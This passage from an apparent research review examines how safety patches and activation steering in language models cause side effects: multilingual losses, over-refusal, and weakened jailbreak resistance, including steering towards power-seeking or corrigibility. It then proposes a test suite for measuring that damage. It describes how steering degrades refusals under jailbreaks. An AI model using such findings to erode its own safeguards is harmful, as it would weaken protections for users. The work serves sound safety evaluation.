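Steering experiments suggest that side effects can grow outside English even when the intended effect does not. Yang and colleagues used SteerScope, their test suite for steering, to compare results in English with the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They steered Gemma-2-2B towards ordinary concepts rather than safety behaviors, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 2. The table shows four of the 13 methods in their main comparison, with the English result first in each pair:

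| Method | Gain in the intended concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple steering vector | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

The intended effect usually carried over to other languages. Loss of relevance was larger outside English for 11 of the 13 methods, and loss of fluency for nine. The 13 include two prompting methods, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Among the other nine, which are steering methods, each kind of loss was larger for seven. The simple steering vector is the most worrying because its side effects more than doubled while its benefit stayed the same. The LoRA result matters more for safety patches because LoRA changes weights, and it also made answers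 less relevant. All four comparison languages have plenty of text online, so the experiment does not show what happens in languages with little.

Steering towards a language can also damage ability in that language. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, tested LSI, an earlier method that adds a vector to stop models from replying in the wrong language. LSI raised the share of text in the right language by one to two points, but lowered question-answering accuracy from 64.4% to 52.8% in a Llama model, from 61.8% to 51.0% in a Qwen model and from 38.5% to 34.8% in a Gemma model.

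In a harder test, users wrote in one language and asked for an answer in another. With LSI, the Llama model's average accuracy fell only from 16.6% to 13.8%, but its accuracy for answers in Swahili fell from 22.2% to 9.1%. A rise from 0.9% to 16.3% for answers in English offset much of the loss in the average. Such losses are avoidable. ReCoVeR, the rival method that Sterz and colleagues propose, changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.4 points in five languages, including Swahili.

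A change aimed at safety may also affect which language a model writes in. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied three models in eight languages using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrow features. In Llama and Qwen, the features linked to safe and harmful answers pointed in similar directions to those that mark the language, especially in late layers. In Gemma, the two kinds were mostly separate. Changing the safety features during generation altered the share of harmful answers but could also make the text less fluent or shift it into another language. A multiple-choice test would not reveal these side effects if a weight patch caused them.

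### Languages without tests

Between them, Shin and Hwang, Liang and colleagues, and *Turning the Spell Around* test weight edits for safety in 11 languages besides English: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Vietnamese. Only Shin and Hwang give both safety and ability scores for individual languages, and they do so only for Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

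No one appears to have published both ability and safety scores for a safety patch in Spanish, French, Portuguese or Russian, although developers could easily find test material in these languages. No one appears to have published both for Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer or the Indigenous languages of the Americas either, and a model's abilities in these languages are likely to be weaker to begin with. Chichewa and Māori have ability scores from *BYOL*, but no safety scores.

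Even in languages that have tests, many of the harmful prompts are translated from English. Liang and colleagues translated all of theirs by machine, and Shin and Hwang used GPT-4o to translate prompts into Korean and Telugu. Translated prompts leave out local slang, requests that mix two languages, and dangers specific to one country.

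## Refusal, honesty and other safety behaviours

A safe model should refuse dangerous requests, be honest, treat social groups fairly and avoid flattering its users. A change that improves one of these behaviours can worsen another, and a developer who tests only the behaviour they meant to improve won't notice. Most of the evidence for these side effects comes from activation steering, because most studies of safety patches measure only how often a model gives harmful answers.

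### Testing many kinds of safety at once

The broadest test is *SteeringSafety*, in which Siu and colleagues sort 18 datasets into nine perspectives:

| Perspective | What the datasets test |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Refusing clearly harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Rejecting toxic statements about social groups |
| Implicit bias | Avoiding stereotypes in multiple-choice questions |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Not contradicting a document in the prompt |
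| Extrinsic hallucination | Not inventing facts when answering from memory |
| Social behaviors | Avoiding flattery, brand favoritism, claims to be human-like and false friendship |
| Reasoning | School science, graduate-level questions, long documents |
| Epistemic integrity | Rejecting common misconceptions; rewording a user's opinion without changing it |
| Normative judgment | Simple moral dilemmas; political views |

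The team steered three models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) with five methods. DIM and ACE remove a direction from the activations, and ACE then adds back a typical amount of it. CAA, PCA and LAT each add a direction, which they find in different ways. For each method, the team kept the setting that changed the target behavior most without greatly changing the model's responses to ordinary instructions.

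Four of the goals were to reduce the two kinds of bias and the two kinds of hallucination. The fifth was to suppress refusals, which is the opposite of what a safety patch does. Siu and colleagues did not steer towards refusal, because earlier researchers had found that doing so makes models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. The refusal results can therefore show that refusal is connected to other behaviors, but they cannot show how those behaviors change when a patch adds refusals.

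The benchmark's measure of side effects is the root mean square change in every score outside the target:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y'_d − y_d)²]

Here y_d is the unsteered model's score on dataset d, y'_d is the steered model's score, and n is the number of datasets outside the target perspective. If steering against hallucination changes four other scores by +2, −2, 0 and −12 points, the squares are 4, 4, 0 and 144. They average 38, so the entanglement is √38, or about 6.2 points, while the mean change is −3 points.

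Squaring removes the distinction between gains and losses, so Siu and colleagues split the squared entanglement into a harmful and a beneficial part. In the example, only two of the four scores fell, but they contribute 37 of the 38, so the harmful share is 97%.

### Side effects on other safety behaviors

The table shows the average entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

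| Affected perspective | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviors | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Normative judgment | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

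Reasoning scores changed by only about one point, and scores on long documents barely moved either, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have found almost nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the largest loss on a social behavior was 76%, and suppressing refusals lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. (The benchmark reports changes as differences between scores, so these should be percentage points.)

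Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total change, whereas neutral noise would help about as much as it hurt. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero, so harmful changes were more common and also tended to be larger. Some of the imbalance arises because suppressing refusals is itself a harmful goal, but recalculating from the table without that column still gives a harmful share of about 78%. High starting scores may explain some of the rest, because a model that already scores 95% has much more room to fall than to rise.

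Some of the smaller figures could be mostly noise. Each social behavior has only about 110 prompts, and another model, GPT-4o, judges the answers. If steering changed the verdict on 22 prompts and was equally likely to help or hurt on each, the score would typically move by about 4 points. The entanglement measure squares changes in score, so random gains and losses don't cancel out. The entanglement of about 4 points between social behaviors and steering against bias or hallucination is therefore weak evidence of a real effect. Suppressing refusals produced 12.9 points, nearly all from lower scores, which is too large to dismiss as noise.

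Steering against hallucination changed the models' political views unpredictably, by as much as 25 points to the right or 28 points to the left depending on the model. Reducing the same kind of hallucination moved Gemma left and Llama right. However, about two thirds of Llama's answers were invalid because it chose neither of the two political statements. The scores are therefore based on the probabilities of the two options, and may exaggerate how much change a user would notice.

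Steering Llama towards better moral judgment improved its score on moral dilemmas by up to 21.2 points. With the steering methods ACE and CAA, the model also contradicted supplied documents less often, but it invented more facts from memory and became more biased on both bias tests.

The side effects depended on the method as well as the goal. With either PCA or CAA, Llama invented facts less often when answering from memory. It also contradicted supplied documents less often with PCA, but more often with CAA.

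Applying the steering only to relevant prompts usually reduced the side effects, but not always. When Siu and colleagues used this approach to make Llama contradict itself less, the model became more biased, did worse on moral dilemmas and complied with more harmful requests. A fixed weight patch is active on every prompt, so its side effects can't be limited in this way.

A better safety score can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, a side effect that aggregate scores did not show.

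A model's bias score can improve even as it produces more stereotypes. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences with 40 stereotypes, 40 counter-stereotypes and 20 irrelevant phrases, and its score is the share of counter-stereotypes. If steering replaces the irrelevant phrases with ten more stereotypes and ten more counter-stereotypes, the score rises from 40% to 50%, but so does the share of stereotypes. Safety patches are usually applied to fine-tuned models, so bias tests for these patches should report each kind of answer separately.

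### Over-refusal after a safety patch

Over-refusal is the most obvious risk of adding a safety vector. Zhao and colleagues measured it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with two sets of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A human annotator judged whether the model had refused. The table also shows how often jailbreaks succeeded with harmful requests that the researchers had not used in training:

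| Version of the model | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OKTest | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0% | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| RESTA with DARE (weight patch) | 66.3% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| SafePatching (weight patch) | 3.3% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Training against harmful answers | 35.2% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| NPO, a gentler form of that training | 18.8% | 18.7% | 26.0% |

Training against harmful answers made the model more likely to refuse all kinds of requests, as expected. RESTA and NPO had worse results, because the models refused more harmless prompts and also complied with more jailbreaks. These models had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A tester who saw only the rise in refusals might have mistaken it for an improvement in safety.

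The original model had not lost any safety, so a typical repair would probably cause less over-refusal. The RESTA result is still a warning for developers who apply the same patch to many models without knowing how much safety each has lost. SafePatching shows that a weight patch can improve both behaviors.

### Three kinds of specificity

Developers can also steer a model to stop refusing harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether this weakens justified refusals. They use the word specificity for the extent to which steering changes only what it should, and distinguish three kinds:

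- **General specificity** means that unrelated abilities survive. They measured it with MMLU, GSM8K and the fluency of the model's text.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviors survive. Here, the model should still refuse plainly harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity** means that those related behaviors also survive under unusual conditions, such as when a jailbreak prompt comes before the harmful request.

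Goyal and Daumé steered four models with five methods. The training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, to help preserve justified refusals. One method, partial orthogonalization, goes further. It finds one direction for over-refusal and another for justified refusal, and removes from the over-refusal direction anything that it shares with the other. These are the results for that method, before and after steering:

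| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | MMLU | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers with jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 55% → 54% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 62% → 60% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 49% → 51% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

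Steering reduced resistance to jailbreaks in all four models, although a developer who looked only at the first three measures would conclude that it was safe. With the other methods included, resistance fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points.

Goyal and Daumé's proposed explanation is that jailbreaks disguise harmful requests as harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, activations for disguised requests were much closer to those for harmless requests than activations for plainly harmful requests were. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking prompts therefore also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones.

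The benchmark results are weak evidence that the models kept their general abilities. Gemma scored 0% on GSM8K before steering, mostly because it did not follow the required answer format, so its score could not fall. Its MMLU score was also close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods lowered MMLU by 7 and 8 points, but the drops were not statistically significant on a test with only 500 questions.

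Goyal and Daumé found the same weakness when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over what the models had learned in training, in cases where the two conflicted. The models still answered accurately without a document, but irrelevant text in the prompt misled them more often.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Steering can also weaken or strengthen refusals even when it targets an unrelated trait. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50.

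The team could predict much of this from geometry. For each steering vector v, they measured its cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction r, then fitted a straight line:

change in jailbreak success per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

In one of the jailbreak tests, this line explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest. For the Qwen model with 14 billion weights, γ₁ was about −181. A vector with a cosine similarity of only −0.1 would therefore raise jailbreak success by about 18 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular vector would.

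The slope was steeper in the larger Qwen models, which the team interprets as greater sensitivity. The steeper slope may also reflect longer steering vectors, which produce a larger change at the same strength.

A vector that made the models more hostile to LGBTQ rights pointed partly in the refusal direction. It made jailbreaks less successful but also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A developer who measured only jailbreaks would have counted the result as a safety improvement.

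Removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 11–25%, so the overlap is probably not the whole cause. The team suggests that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

### Removing the harmful part of a steering vector

In August 2026, two members of the same team published a more successful method. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that the safety cost of a steering vector is largely separable from its intended effect. Instead of removing the known refusal direction, their method, CAST, learns which direction to remove:

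v' = v − r(rᵀv)

It then stretches v' back to the original length of v. For example, if v is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), removing r leaves (0, 4), and stretching gives (0, 5). The method adjusts r to meet three goals:

1. On harmful requests, the steered model should be at least as likely to refuse as the unsteered model.
2. On prompts about the intended behavior, its answers should stay close to those under the original steering.
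3. On harmless requests, it should be no more likely to refuse than the unsteered model.

The method treats the last two goals as limits. Whenever the current r exceeds a limit, the method gives that goal more weight.

Li and Kasneci tested three models. They steered them towards power-seeking, towards confidence in their own language abilities, and towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from people. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded over seven conditions, six with jailbreaks and one without:

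| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed (CAST) | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors left both Qwen models safer than they had been without steering, and brought the Llama model close to its original level of safety. The method also worked against three kinds of jailbreak not used in training. The corrigibility result for Llama is especially relevant because corrigibility is itself a safety goal. The original corrigibility vector raised the success rate of harmful requests by 18.4 points, while the corrected one raised it by only 1.6.

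On average, the corrected vectors kept most or all of the intended effect: 105% in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama. Li and Kasneci suggest that values exceed 100% because the harmful part had been working against the intended effect. A simpler possible explanation is that stretching the vector strengthens everything that remains.

On XSTest, no corrected vector raised false refusals by more than 3.2 points above the unsteered model. The limit on false refusals kept this increase small. In the corrigibility experiment with Llama, removing that limit raised false refusals by 13.2 points, and removing both limits raised them by 50.4 points. Without these limits, the easiest way to restore safety was to make the model refuse much more often.

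The results support, with reservations, the view that side effects are separable. At a higher steering strength, the corrected corrigibility vector still raised the success rate of one jailbreak against Llama by 12.5 points. The correction also did not reduce the loss in arithmetic. Llama's GSM8K score fell by 5.6 to 6.8 points under the original vectors and by 6.2 to 7.2 points under the corrected ones. Li and Kasneci designed the method to restore refusals, so this loss does not prove that the damage to arithmetic is inseparable.

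Removing one direction was enough for each vector, but each vector needed a different one. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for the three behaviors and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, which cut the rise in successful harmful requests from 10.6 points to 4.7. Learning a direction for that vector instead brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level. A developer would therefore need to repeat the training for each new vector, and each run takes about 90 minutes on one high-end processor for the smaller models.

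LSSF, SafePatching and TRACE apply comparable ideas to weight patches, but only SafePatching came with a test of over-refusal.

The method of Li and Kasneci also carries over exactly to edits of a bias, which are equivalent to adding the same vector at every token. For a patch that changes a whole weight matrix by ΔW, the corresponding correction would be

ΔW' = (I − rrᵀ)ΔW

which stops the patch from changing the matrix's output along r. But a patch like RESTA might need a different direction for each matrix that it changes, and the steering results can't show whether removing those directions would preserve the patch's benefit.

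## What a test suite for collateral damage should contain

Developers need more than one benchmark to find out what a safety patch has damaged, because a model can lose arithmetic, calibration, long-context retrieval or resistance to jailbreaks while its other scores stay the same. Researchers have published several suites that test many behaviors at once. These were built mainly for activation steering, but most of the tests would work just as well on a patched model.

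### Five existing suites

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, steered two Gemma-2 models towards hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the user's instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The combined score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. A fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

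*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each steering method with three pass-or-fail gates. The method must change the target behavior, preserve scores on four ability tests, and keep working when the prompt changes, for example when a role-play instruction comes first. The methods differed widely. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, one called CAA raised accuracy on a hallucination test from 58% to 84%, while another based on principal components lowered it to 28%.

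Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, test whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, using the same 70 questions in 32 languages. The other two suites are SteeringSafety, from Siu and colleagues, and SteerScope, from Yang and colleagues. The table shows what each suite covers, with a dash for what it omits:

| | AxBench | SteeringSafety | FaithSteer-BENCH | CLaS-Bench | SteerScope |
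|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | – | Science, facts from memory | MMLU and similar tests | – | MMLU |
| Multi-step reasoning | – | GPQA, answer letter only | – | – | Easiest level of MATH |
| Instruction following | Relevance only | – | – | Relevance only | IFEval, relevance |
| Calibration | – | – | – | – | – |
| Long contexts | – | 180 questions | – | – | – |
| Other languages | – | – | Translated prompts | 32 languages | Four languages |
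| Free-text quality | Fluency | – | – | – | Fluency |
| Refusing harmful requests | – | Yes | As a steering target | – | Yes |
| Over-refusal | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Bias and honesty | – | Yes | As steering targets | – | Yes |
| Altered prompts | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Weight changes | LoRA, full fine-tuning | – | – | – | LoRA, full fine-tuning |

None of the five suites measures calibration, and only SteeringSafety has a test with long inputs. None tests a safety patch. AxBench and SteerScope include two kinds of weight change, but they train the model to bring up a concept, not to refuse. SteeringSafety lists weight modifications as a future extension of its suite.

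The suites also test mostly short answers. Yang and colleagues judge fluency on at most 128 tokens, and Siu and colleagues stop every answer at 64. A model that never finishes its answers, like Llama 3.1 when Raj steered it, could pass both checks.

### SteerScope and the prompting baseline

SteerScope, published in October 2026, covers the widest range of abilities of the five. Its 15 metrics are:

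- one for the intended effect, which is how clearly an answer expresses the target concept;
- eleven for side effects: fluency, relevance, language understanding, MMLU, MATH, IFEval, TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones;
- one for how much of the effect remains in other languages;
- two for how much the result depends on the number and choice of training examples.

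Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Nineteen were forms of activation steering, and the other four were LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting. The targets were 500 ordinary concepts, although the slower tests used only 50 of them and full fine-tuning only 20. For methods with an adjustable strength, the team tried several strengths, usually 14.

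To combine the side effects, they divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged the eleven results, counting gains as negative losses. For example, a fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 on a 0-to-2 scale counts as 0.10, and a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 55% counts as 0.05.

The better of the two prompting methods uses another model to write a short instruction for each concept and places it before the user's question. The most effective steering methods had a stronger effect than this, but every one that did also had larger side effects. One of them, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

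The result does not depend much on treating all eleven side effects as equally important. The team drew a million random sets of importance weights and checked whether any other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. None did in at least 99.8% of the draws for each model. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, this fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

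Methods that trained their steering vectors also tended to do better than methods that calculated them from average activations, much as TRACE's trained patch did better than RESTA's safety vector.

Prompting is an essential baseline for safety patches, but a fair comparison has to include jailbreaks. Unlike a steering vector that makes a model mention bridges, a safety patch has to work even when some users try to defeat it. An instruction to refuse dangerous requests might work well on plain requests but fail against a jailbreak.

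Prompting is not always the best method, either. In *CLaS-Bench*, a simple steering vector was better on average than a prompt at making a Llama model reply in a particular language. Results also depend on how carefully each method is applied. Sparse autoencoders did badly in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought them close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark by using a supervised procedure to select and label the features. A developer will therefore learn little from comparing a patch with a prompt if far more work went into the patch.

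Prompting and retraining also have side effects. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite texts and measured changes in reading difficulty, formality, text length and variety of vocabulary. They reported what fraction of the total change was at right angles to the requested change. Suppose a user asks a model to raise difficulty by 0.3 and leave formality unchanged, and the model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The total change has length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and its unwanted component is 0.4, so the measure is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

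The median for Llama-3.3-70B, the best Llama model tested, was 0.718. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem, and reinforcement learning only reduced it. A patch with some side effects may still be the best option available, but a developer can find that out only by testing the alternatives in the same way.

### A proposed suite

The suite below is a proposal that combines existing tests. Most of these tests have already revealed damage from steering or merging that headline benchmarks missed.

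| Ability | Tests | What to measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | MATH at all levels, GPQA | Accuracy with full written solutions | Arithmetic can collapse while MMLU barely moves |
| Instruction following | IFEval, IFBench | Share of prompts with every instruction obeyed | Merging can spare familiar instructions but not unusual ones |
| Knowledge and calibration | MMLU-Pro | Accuracy, ECE, Brier score, error rate among the most confident quarter of answers | Confidence can become misleading while accuracy stays level |
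| Long-context retrieval | RULER at 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens | Share of hidden facts found at each length | Steering that did no harm at 1,000 tokens cost 25 points at 16,000 |
| Languages | MGSM, Belebele and MultiJail in Chinese, Thai, Bengali and Swahili | Ability and safety in each language, share of answers in the right language | Losses can be confined to one language |
| Free text | Summaries, open questions | Unfinished answers, repeated word pairs, invented facts | Multiple-choice scores miss all three |
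| Over-refusal | XSTest, OKTest | Share of harmless prompts refused | A model that refuses everything looks safe on harmful requests |
| Robustness | Harmful requests with jailbreaks, role-play instructions or a long document in front | Share of safe answers in the worst condition | Models can refuse plain requests and still become easier to jailbreak |
| Other safety behaviors | BBQ, TruthfulQA, DarkBench | A separate score for each behavior | Suppressing refusals did most harm to social behaviors |
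| Tool use and conversation | BFCL, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, hostile instructions followed | None of the five suites tests either |

BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and DarkBench tests for flattery and other manipulative behavior. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, sometimes over several turns of conversation. AgentDojo gives the model tasks that require tools and hides hostile instructions in some of the data the tools return.

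The evidence on tool use and conversation is limited but mildly encouraging. A fine-tuned model kept its skill with tools after being merged with its aligned original, and SafePatching slightly raised a score for multi-turn conversation. However, small losses in accuracy per call add up over a long task. If one wrong call ruins a task with 30 calls, a drop in accuracy per call from 99% to 98% cuts the completion rate from 74% to 55%.

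Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test because other scores do not predict it. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each side effect. In the larger model, most of the rankings were similar, but the over-refusal ranking correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

A reasonable rule is to choose questions on which the unpatched model scores between 30% and 80%, so that the test is neither too hard nor too easy. The strongest current models would need harder mathematics and science questions than those in the table. On tests of over-refusal and simple retrieval, a score near the top is normal, and the developer should look for any clear drop in the score.

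Free text is the hardest part to score. Wu and colleagues checked AxBench's automatic judge against five people, and its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs. The people agreed with one another about equally well (0.57). Such a judge can detect a change in the average over hundreds of answers, but its score for a single answer means little. A test suite can count unfinished answers and repeated word pairs without a judge, as long as the length limit is generous, like the 4,096 tokens that Raj allowed.

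### Running the tests

The procedure matters as much as the choice of tests. This one is also a proposal, though it borrows steps from several of the suites:

1. Before testing anything, write down the refusal rate that the patch must reach and the largest acceptable loss on each test.
2. Divide the questions in each test into a tuning set and a final set. Keep some tests out of tuning entirely, such as calibration, long-context retrieval and one low-resource language.
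3. Try patch strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on the tuning sets, and plot every score against the strength.
4. Choose the weakest patch that reaches the required refusal rate within the acceptable losses, and fix its strength.
5. Test it on the final sets and the reserved tests, using the same prompts, chat template and generation settings as for the unpatched model.
6. Run the same tests on a random patch of equal size, on the unpatched model with a safety prompt, and on a version retrained on safety examples. Adjust the prompt and the retraining to reach the same refusal rate as the patch, if they can.

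Fixing a patch's strength before the final test keeps a lucky result from being mistaken for a good patch. Many of the steered models that Raj retested this way failed. Wu and colleagues choose the strength on half of their instructions and report results on the other half. Ding and colleagues go further and keep the same strength under every altered prompt, since a developer cannot adjust a model for each user. Yang and colleagues used all of their English evaluation prompts to choose one strength for their cross-language tests, and they acknowledge that this may slightly inflate the English results.

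The sweep in step 3 can also help explain the damage. In SteerScope, weak steering sometimes raised MMLU scores, but reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The gain therefore depended on the vector's direction and was not just an effect of disturbing the model slightly.

A developer can do the same with a patch by testing it at strengths λ and −λ. If the loss expansion holds, half the difference between the two changes in loss is the slope term, λg·p, and their average is the curvature term, ½λ²pᵀHp. For the imaginary patch whose formatting loss rose by 0.105 at λ = 0.5, the rise at λ = −0.5 would be 0.095. The slope term is then 0.005 and the curvature term is 0.100, so nearly all the damage comes from curvature. The reversed patch should never be released, because it would make the model less safe.

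The random patch should have the same norm as the real one in every weight matrix, and the same rank if the real patch is a LoRA update. Otherwise it might heavily change layers that the real patch hardly changes. Several random patches are better than one, because a single one may be unusually harmless.

Random changes are still a weak control, because they rarely point in the few directions that affect an ability most, whereas almost any training might. Yang and colleagues include a stricter control. They shuffle the labels that mark which examples contain the concept, then calculate a steering vector in the usual way. An equivalent for patches would be to train on the same prompts with ordinary, safe answers that teach no refusals, and to scale the resulting weight change to the same length as the safety patch. If this does as much harm as the patch, the damage probably comes from training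 in general and not from learning to refuse.

### How many questions a test needs

Small tests can't rule out small losses. When a patched and an unpatched model answer the same n questions, the uncertainty depends mainly on the share q of questions that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. If gains and losses are about equal, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(q/n)

A test needs about 2,700 questions to rule out a true loss of one percentage point in accuracy with one-sided 95% confidence, assuming the patch changes 10% of the answers between right and wrong but measured accuracy stays the same. With n questions, the margin of error is 1.645 × √(0.10/n), which must be no more than 0.01.

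Testing both models on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the models were tested on separate sets of questions and each scored 70%, the same precision would take about 11,400 questions per model. This is a good reason not to compare a patched model's score with one from somebody else's paper.

The table applies the formula to some of the tests in SteeringSafety, assuming again that 10% of answers change and the measured loss is zero:

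| Test | Questions | Smallest loss that it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 448 | 2.5 points |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 180 | 3.9 points |
| Each social behavior | About 110 | 5.0 points |

The uncertainty grows with the share of answers that change. If that share is 20%, the two-sided 95% margin for Raj's 64 GSM8K questions is 1.96 × √(0.20/64), or about 11 points.

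Even 2,700 questions are too few in practice. With that many, any measured loss makes a patch fail, and a harmless patch will show a measured loss about half the time. Giving a harmless patch an 80% chance of passing takes about 6,200 questions.

The problem gets worse when a patch has to pass many tests. If a harmless patch has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising this to 90% requires a 99% chance on each test, which takes about 15,800 questions per test for a one-point limit and about 1,750 for a three-point limit.

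A limit of three points is therefore more realistic for most abilities. Where a smaller drop would matter, developers can measure the model's loss on correct answers instead of its accuracy. That loss rises when the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 60%, even though accuracy may not change.

Expected calibration error averages the sizes of the gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy, ignoring their direction. Random gaps therefore don't cancel out, and a small sample makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. The developer should test the original and patched models on the same questions, then recalculate the difference in their calibration error on many random resamples of those questions to see how much it varies.

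### False alarms and misleading averages

A suite can also show damage that isn't there. If a patch is harmless and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real tests are rarely independent, since the same weakness can lower several scores, but a long list of results will usually contain a few that look worrying by chance.

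One solution is to require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% by 20 would limit each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25% and keep the overall rate below 5%. Siu and colleagues use a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they call significant. Both corrections make real losses harder to detect.

It may be better to repeat any failed test on new questions. A harmless patch has a 0.25% chance of failing the same test twice, so the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm across 20 tests is about 5%. Repeating only the failed tests adds little work, but a patch that does moderate damage can pass the second time. The second set of questions should therefore be larger than the first.

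Averaging the results into a single score would avoid the problem of many tests, but it can hide one large loss, just as an average over languages can. An average side effect of 0.02 over SteerScope's eleven metrics could mean that every score fell by two points, or that ten rose by one point and the eleventh fell by 32.

*CLaS-Bench* provides a real example. Its score combines the share of answers in the requested language with their relevance to the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the team compared a steering vector, calculated from average activations in each language, with a simple request in English to answer in that language:

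| Requested language | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 97.0 | 57.4 |
| Spanish | 94.7 | 74.7 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 83.8 |
| Georgian | 32.9 | 80.3 |
| Maltese | 15.6 | 68.7 |
| Tibetan | 8.5 | 33.5 |
| Average of all 32 languages | 84.5 | 67.7 |

Steering did 17 points better on average but 53 points worse in Maltese. Someone choosing a method from the average alone would have made the model much worse for Maltese speakers. A report on a patch should give every score separately and put the largest loss next to the average.

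### The case against a large suite

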